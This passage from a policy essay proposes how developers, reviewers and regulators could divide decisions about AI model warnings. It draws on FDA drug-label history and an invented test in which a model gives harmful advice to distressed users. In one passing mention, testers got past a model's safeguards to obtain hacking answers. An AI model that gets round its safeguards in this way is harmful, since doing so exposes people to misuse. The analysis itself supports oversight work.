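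One remedy is to make each company pass on its uncertainties. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has outlined what AI Now Institute calls a "cascading" approach, in which each party has duties suited to its stage and discloses the risks it couldn't evaluate. A developer might state that it had never tested the model on children's doses, so the hospital would know where to focus its effort. Such a statement would be easy to write, and drug labels have similar ones about groups of patients that the trials left out.

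The argument also depends on the deployer and the user having the same interests. A hospital mostly shares its users' interests, but the employer sorting job applications may prefer not to draw attention to the model's faults. Deployers can therefore write good practical instructions, but they are poor judges of what to tell people whose interests differ from theirs.

Individual users are in a weaker position to decide on warnings because they can't compare one bad answer with a million others, but they are more useful as a source of evidence. NTIA calls the FDA's database of adverse incidents exemplary and thinks a similar one would let both users of AI and people subjected to it report harm. It also warns of over-reporting if nobody defines what belongs in the database. A chatbot with a billion users could easily produce thousands of complaints a day about answers that were merely annoying.

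### Capture of regulators and reviewers

Premise 3 of the case for a regulator, that the agency earns nothing from sales, is true only in a narrow sense. Regulators can be "captured", meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee.

By one 2022 estimate, companies' fees fund 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money, and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. AI Now Institute thinks this weakens the FDA considerably. The fees probably don't secure approvals directly, and the agency did refuse the warning Pfizer proposed for Depo-Provera, even though approving it would have been easier. But the fees do make reviews faster, and drugs approved close to the deadline have had more safety problems later.

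Officials may also hope to work for the companies they regulate. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. As commissioner he had promoted copies of biological drugs, and Pfizer makes such copies. The timing is not evidence that he favored Pfizer in office, just as Curtis Wright's job at Purdue doesn't show who wrote the sentence in OxyContin's label. The usual remedy is to ban such moves, but a ban makes it harder for agencies to hire good people. This would be especially difficult in AI, where developers can pay far more than a government can.

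Regulating AI adds a conflict of interest that regulating drugs doesn't have. An agency that tests large models needs a lot of computing power, and the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI products the agency would oversee.

Independent reviewers face similar pressures, though money isn't always the main one. Donations fund METR, but developers have also given it access to models and free use of them. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. A reviewer can meet both conditions and still need the developer's permission to review its models the following year.

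The terms of a review can also be restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would never see a vetoed review, so they can't tell from published ones how often vetoes happen. METR's November review had better terms. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing part.

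So far METR hasn't behaved like a captured reviewer. In May it wrote of Anthropic's February report on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and Anthropic later gave it more access. But Anthropic chose METR, and a developer with more to hide could choose a more lenient reviewer. Cotra responds that publishing the evidence makes an overly friendly reviewer easier to spot, though this works only for evidence that is safe to publish.

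The choice of reviewers will matter more as their number grows. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm. AI Now names Accenture among the consultancies that enter industries with outside audits, and notes that such firms frequently work for a regulator and the companies it regulates at the same time. In September, Altman promised employee-level access, but nobody could make OpenAI keep that promise. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible but points out that they will get less access than Altman promised.

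A law could require developers to give outside reviewers access, as Illinois will do for its annual audits from 2028. But in Illinois the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may be reluctant to call a system card misleading. An agency could instead assign reviewers from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all large developers. Some assigned reviewers would know a company's systems less well than a reviewer who had worked with the company for years. A law would also have to set the levy, because developers who could renegotiate it every few years would gain the same kind of influence that drug companies have over the FDA.

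## A worked example of dividing the decisions for one model

Each possible decider is good at some of the six decisions about a warning and bad at others, so it makes sense to divide the decisions among them. The invented case below follows one test result through decisions divided this way until it reaches the public.

A developer about to release a general-purpose model has run 100 test conversations, each at least 50 messages long, in which another AI plays a user in distress. Two clinicians read the transcripts and found harmful advice in three. In two of these, the model agreed that seeing a therapist was pointless, and in the third it encouraged the user to stop taking a prescribed drug.

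### How sure the developer can be

The measured rate is 3%, but because it rests on only three cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. If a deployer's service handles 10,000 conversations like these each month, the best estimate is that 300 contain harmful advice, but the real number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 850. Finding 30 cases in 1,000 conversations would narrow the interval to between about 2% and 4.3%.

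Two honest drafters could describe this result very differently:

- "Even in long conversations, the model rarely gave harmful advice to distressed users (3%)."
- "The model may give harmful advice in up to 1 in 12 long conversations with people in distress."

The "rarely" version uses the best estimate, and the "1 in 12" version uses the highest plausible rate given the test results. Neither mentions that distressed people tend to come back. At a rate of 3%, someone who has ten such conversations has about a 26% chance of getting harmful advice at least once, if the conversations are independent.

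Developers already face this choice. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reports how often the model responded appropriately throughout long conversations about suicide and self-harm. With the standing instructions Anthropic adds in its own app, the rate was 96%, give or take 6 points. Through the API, which other companies use to build on the model, it was 58%, give or take 14 points. If that is a 95% margin, the test had only about 50 conversations. A response can be less than "appropriate" without being harmful, so these figures aren't comparable with the invented 3%.

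Anthropic says in the card's summary that new instructions in its app largely dealt with the model's problems in this area. That is fair to people who use the app. But a deployer building a counseling service gets the model without those instructions and has to read as far as page 79 to find the 58% figure, though Anthropic encourages such deployers to add comparable safeguards.

### Who makes each decision

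| Decision | Who makes it in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | The developer, but the reviewer can read all 100 transcripts and the regulator can ask for them |
| Who drafts the text | The developer, which links each statement to the evidence for it |
| Who approves the wording | The developer, though the reviewer may publish a dissent next to it |
| Who can force a later change | The regulator, within 10 working days of the release or of new evidence |
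| Who checks the text against the evidence | An external reviewer whom the regulator assigns |
| Who pays if the warning was inadequate | The developer |

The regulator can order the developer to strengthen a warning, correct a claim or describe the evidence more accurately. It can't order the developer to delete a warning, but if it thinks one is exaggerated, it can make the developer add that the evidence is weak. The developer can strengthen a warning at any time, but has to give notice and reasons before weakening it.

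If the regulator does nothing within its 10 days, the text stands, but this does not count as approval. If silence counted as approval, the developer could later tell a court that the government had accepted its wording, even if nobody at the agency had time to read it.

### Three texts from one finding

The developer should first try to fix the problem. Suppose it adds standing instructions to its own app, repeats the test and finds no harmful advice in 100 conversations. The true rate could still be about 3%, so the developer can't conclude that the instructions solved the problem. If the instructions had no effect, and three of the 200 conversations across both tests were going to produce harmful advice anyway, all three would fall in the first test about one time in eight. The developer can report the improvement but can't drop the warning.

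It then writes three texts.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| System card | In 100 simulated conversations of 50 or more messages with a distressed user, the model gave harmful advice in 3 (95% interval 0.6% to 8.5%). It discouraged therapy twice and encouraged stopping a prescribed drug once. With the instructions we use in our own app, we found no cases in another 100, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. We have not measured the rate with real users. |
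| Usage policy | If you offer this model to people who may be in distress, you must use our safety instructions or equivalent ones, test your product in long conversations, and refer users in crisis to a person. We require this because the model without those instructions gave harmful advice in 3 of 100 tests. |
| In-product notice, when a long conversation shows signs of distress | This assistant can give bad advice. Don't stop a medicine or put off getting help because of what it wrote. Tap here to talk to a person. |

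The notice leaves out the percentage because someone in distress can't do much with it. The developer should also test the notice before relying on it.

Anthropic (2026) already publishes a plain-language summary of each card on its Transparency Hub. These summaries fall between the card and the notice, and would be a good place for the invented finding. But their subjects vary from model to model. The summary for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Haiku 5.5, released nine days later, covers elections and the misuse of agents. Neither gives results for conversations with people in distress. A deployer choosing between the models would need both summaries to use the same headings.

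### When the parties disagree

All three failures came after the 40th message, so the developer adds a sentence to the card: "The problem occurs only in unusually long conversations." The reviewer objects that the test included no short conversations, so it can't show that they are safe. The developer replies that its staff have used the model for months without seeing the problem, and keeps the sentence.

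The reviewer then publishes a dissent of a few lines directly below the sentence. The developer can reply to the dissent but can't edit it, except to remove details that would be dangerous to publish, and it must mark each removal. Six working days after release, the regulator orders the developer to replace the sentence with "We did not test shorter conversations." The developer may appeal, but the new wording stays up during the appeal.

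The Fable 5 card is a partial precedent for printing an outsider's findings. In it, Anthropic quotes a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose testers had found within hours a way to get answers to single questions about hacking, but had not managed to make the model complete long attacks reliably. Readers can compare this statement with Anthropic's own summary, which calls breaking the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The institute added, "These are interim results from a compressed testing window". A reviewer who runs out of time could similarly mark a statement as unchecked instead of rushing to accept it.

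The regulator can also be wrong. If it ordered a warning that the model "makes depression worse", the reviewer could dissent too, because the test measured bad advice, not its effect on anyone's illness. An American developer could also object on free-speech grounds.

Suppose a user of a companion app later stops taking a drug on the model's advice and is badly hurt. The user's lawyers could obtain the drafts, the dissent and the developer's reply. If the developer had kept a reassuring sentence despite a written objection, it would find it hard to claim it had no reason to doubt that sentence. This gives the developer some incentive to resolve the disagreement before release, but its lawyers may fight even reasonable dissents for the same reason.

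### How fast the process has to be

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) give the dates of eleven model launches from February 5 to October 7, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) add Fable 5.2 on November 9. The median gap between launches was 21 days, and the shortest was six. But these launches include several kinds of model, so for warnings it is more useful to know how long one model stays the newest of its kind.

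| Opus model | Launch in 2026 | Days until the next Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | February 5 | 70 |
| 4.7 | April 16 | 42 |
| 4.8 | May 28 | 57 |
| 5 | July 24 | 60 |
| 5.5 | September 22 | Still the newest on November 9 |

Anthropic's new Opus models have come out an average of 57 days apart. Merck and the FDA negotiated over Vioxx's label for 14 months, and at Anthropic's pace about seven new Opus models would appear in that time. Even the FDA's current procedure for ordering a label change, which can take 90 days, would usually finish after the next Opus model had come out.

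The invented case follows this timetable.

| Working day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer sends the draft texts and the linked evidence to the reviewer and the regulator |
| 3 | The reviewer sends questions |
| 5 | The developer answers and revises the texts |
| 7 | The reviewer accepts the texts or writes a dissent |
| 8 | The developer releases the model with the texts and any dissent |
| 18 | The regulator's last day to order a change |
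| 20 | The developer's last day to publish the ordered text |

The last step comes about 16 calendar days after release. An Opus model stays the newest for 57 days on average, so the final text would be in place for roughly 41 of those days. A party that misses a deadline loses its turn, as in the FDA's procedure.

The developer would lose at most seven working days before release, and fewer if it used that time to finish its other preparations. A wait of that length has precedent, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Several launches close together would be harder to handle. Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days, which would have required two or three review teams at once.

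### What to agree on beforehand

A review can take days instead of months only if the parties don't have to argue about methods during it. Before any model reaches the reviewer, they would need to agree on:

- what counts as harmful advice, and how to count a transcript on which two clinicians disagree;
- how many conversations to run, how long they should be and what the simulated users are like;
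- which words go with which numbers;
- which headings every card must have;
- what access the reviewer gets, with the confidentiality agreement already signed.

The rule about words would settle the dispute between the two drafters. For instance, the parties could reserve "rarely" for results where the upper end of the 95% interval is below 1%. With three failures in 100 conversations, the upper end is 8.5%, so the developer couldn't use the word. Even with no failures, it would need to test more than 300 conversations.

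*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for describing the review itself. It covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, who reviewed their work, and the test's assumptions and limitations. The researchers scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, and found that only seven specified the auditors' resources. Three gave details such as how the auditors were chosen or any conflicts of interest, and these mostly concerned people who took part in the tests, not the main auditors.

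None of the 20 reports had criteria for when its findings would become obsolete. In the invented case, the developer could write that the result no longer applies if it retrains the model or lets the model remember earlier conversations. Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, several of whom wanted guidance on timeframes before an evaluation starts. One said that the time an evaluation takes is often hard to measure when the situation is chaotic.

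### What the review would cost

The hours below are assumptions, apart from the number of transcripts.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician rereads every transcript | 100 at 15 minutes each | 25 |
| Another clinician checks a sample | 20 at 15 minutes each | 5 |
| A statistician repeats the analysis | One day | 8 |
| The lead reviewer compares the texts with the evidence and writes any dissent | Two days | 16 |
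| The developer's staff draft, link and answer questions | Five days | 40 |
| The regulator's staff read the file | Two days | 16 |
| Total | | 110 |

If each transcript takes half an hour, the total rises to 140 hours. The reviewer's share would be 54 hours, which is within the range that outside testers already spend. According to the Fable 5 card, the testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours attacking the model's safeguards on a single task, and Trajectory Labs spent about ten days on several tasks.

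A card with ten findings of this size would take 1,100 hours, so twelve launches a year would take 13,200 hours, about seven people's work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year. The cost could be lower, because consecutive models share many tests and much of their text, or higher if the parties often go to court. Finding enough clinicians and testers who are independent of the developers will probably be harder than paying for the work.

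### Three real cases under the same rules

The outcome for Vioxx would probably have been different, because the FDA could have ordered a label change instead of negotiating one. If the 10 days had started when the FDA's advisers met in February 2001, doctors could have had a new label by March, about 13 months sooner. Merck's sales staff would then have lost their excuse for not discussing the VIGOR trial.

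A reviewer with Merck's data could also have objected in public to the naproxen explanation and to the missing trials. Graham testified that a 2002 study found that naproxen did not affect the risk of heart attacks. Such new evidence would have given the FDA another chance to order a label change. But the FDA was still collecting data in 2001 and might have let the deadline pass. It is also uncertain how many heart attacks an earlier label would have prevented, since Graham saw no effect on high-dose prescribing when the label did change.

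Women would probably have had Depo-Provera's brain tumor warning 22 months earlier, because Pfizer could have published it in February 2024 without the FDA's consent. The FDA couldn't have kept the warning off the label, but it could have made Pfizer add that the evidence came only from observational studies and was weaker for the low-dose pills. Some women on the pills might have worried needlessly.

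Pfizer would also have lost its main defense in court, because nobody could have forbidden the warning. But the scheme would not have helped with the years before 2023, because it governs what a company does with evidence, and the women's complaint is partly that Pfizer didn't look for any.

For Fable 5, the regulator's power would have made no difference, because readers found the hidden safeguard within hours and Anthropic reversed its policy within two days. The review before release might have helped, because a reviewer comparing the card with the launch announcement would have had a good chance of noticing that the announcement left out one of the new safeguards. This would work only if the scheme covered announcements as well as the three usual texts.

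Avoiding the mistake would have been better than correcting it quickly. Interconnects praised the speed of the change but thought it did not fully restore trust. However, the launch came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). A company in that position might be very reluctant to wait seven days for a reviewer.

### Two lighter versions

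With **redlines only**, the developer publishes its first complete draft, the final text and every later change, without outside review. This might take a few hours per model, and developers could start immediately. If the invented developer's first draft said "up to 1 in 12" and the final card said "rarely", anyone could see the change and ask about it.

This version gives up the check against the evidence. If the first draft already contained "rarely", the redline would show no change. Staff would also soon learn to settle awkward questions before anyone saved a first draft. For Vioxx, redlines would have been valuable because they would have revealed what the FDA wanted and Merck refused. They would have helped little with Fable 5 if the hidden safeguard was never in a draft of the announcement.

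**Outsiders could review only the findings above a risk threshold.** Most findings would then get no outside review. If three in ten qualified, the yearly total would fall from 13,200 hours to about 4,000. Anthropic already has a threshold for a related purpose. Its safety framework requires it to publish a risk analysis when a new model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has publicly analyzed.

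But capability is a poor guide to dangers like the one in the invented case. In the long self-harm conversations, Opus 4.8 responded appropriately 61% of the time through the API, compared with 70% for the more capable Mythos Preview. The margins of error overlap, but a threshold based on capability could easily exempt the model that needed the review more. It would be better to list subjects that always qualify for review, such as self-harm, drug doses and children, though reviewers would miss any danger that nobody thought to list.

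A numerical threshold can also fail by chance. Suppose the rule required a review whenever a model gave harmful advice in at least 3 of 100 conversations. A model with a true rate of exactly 3% would escape review in about 42% of tests, because it would give harmful advice two or fewer times. A developer could also repeat the test until it got a lower number. The rule should therefore use the top of the confidence interval and count every run, which would give the developer a reason to test more conversations.
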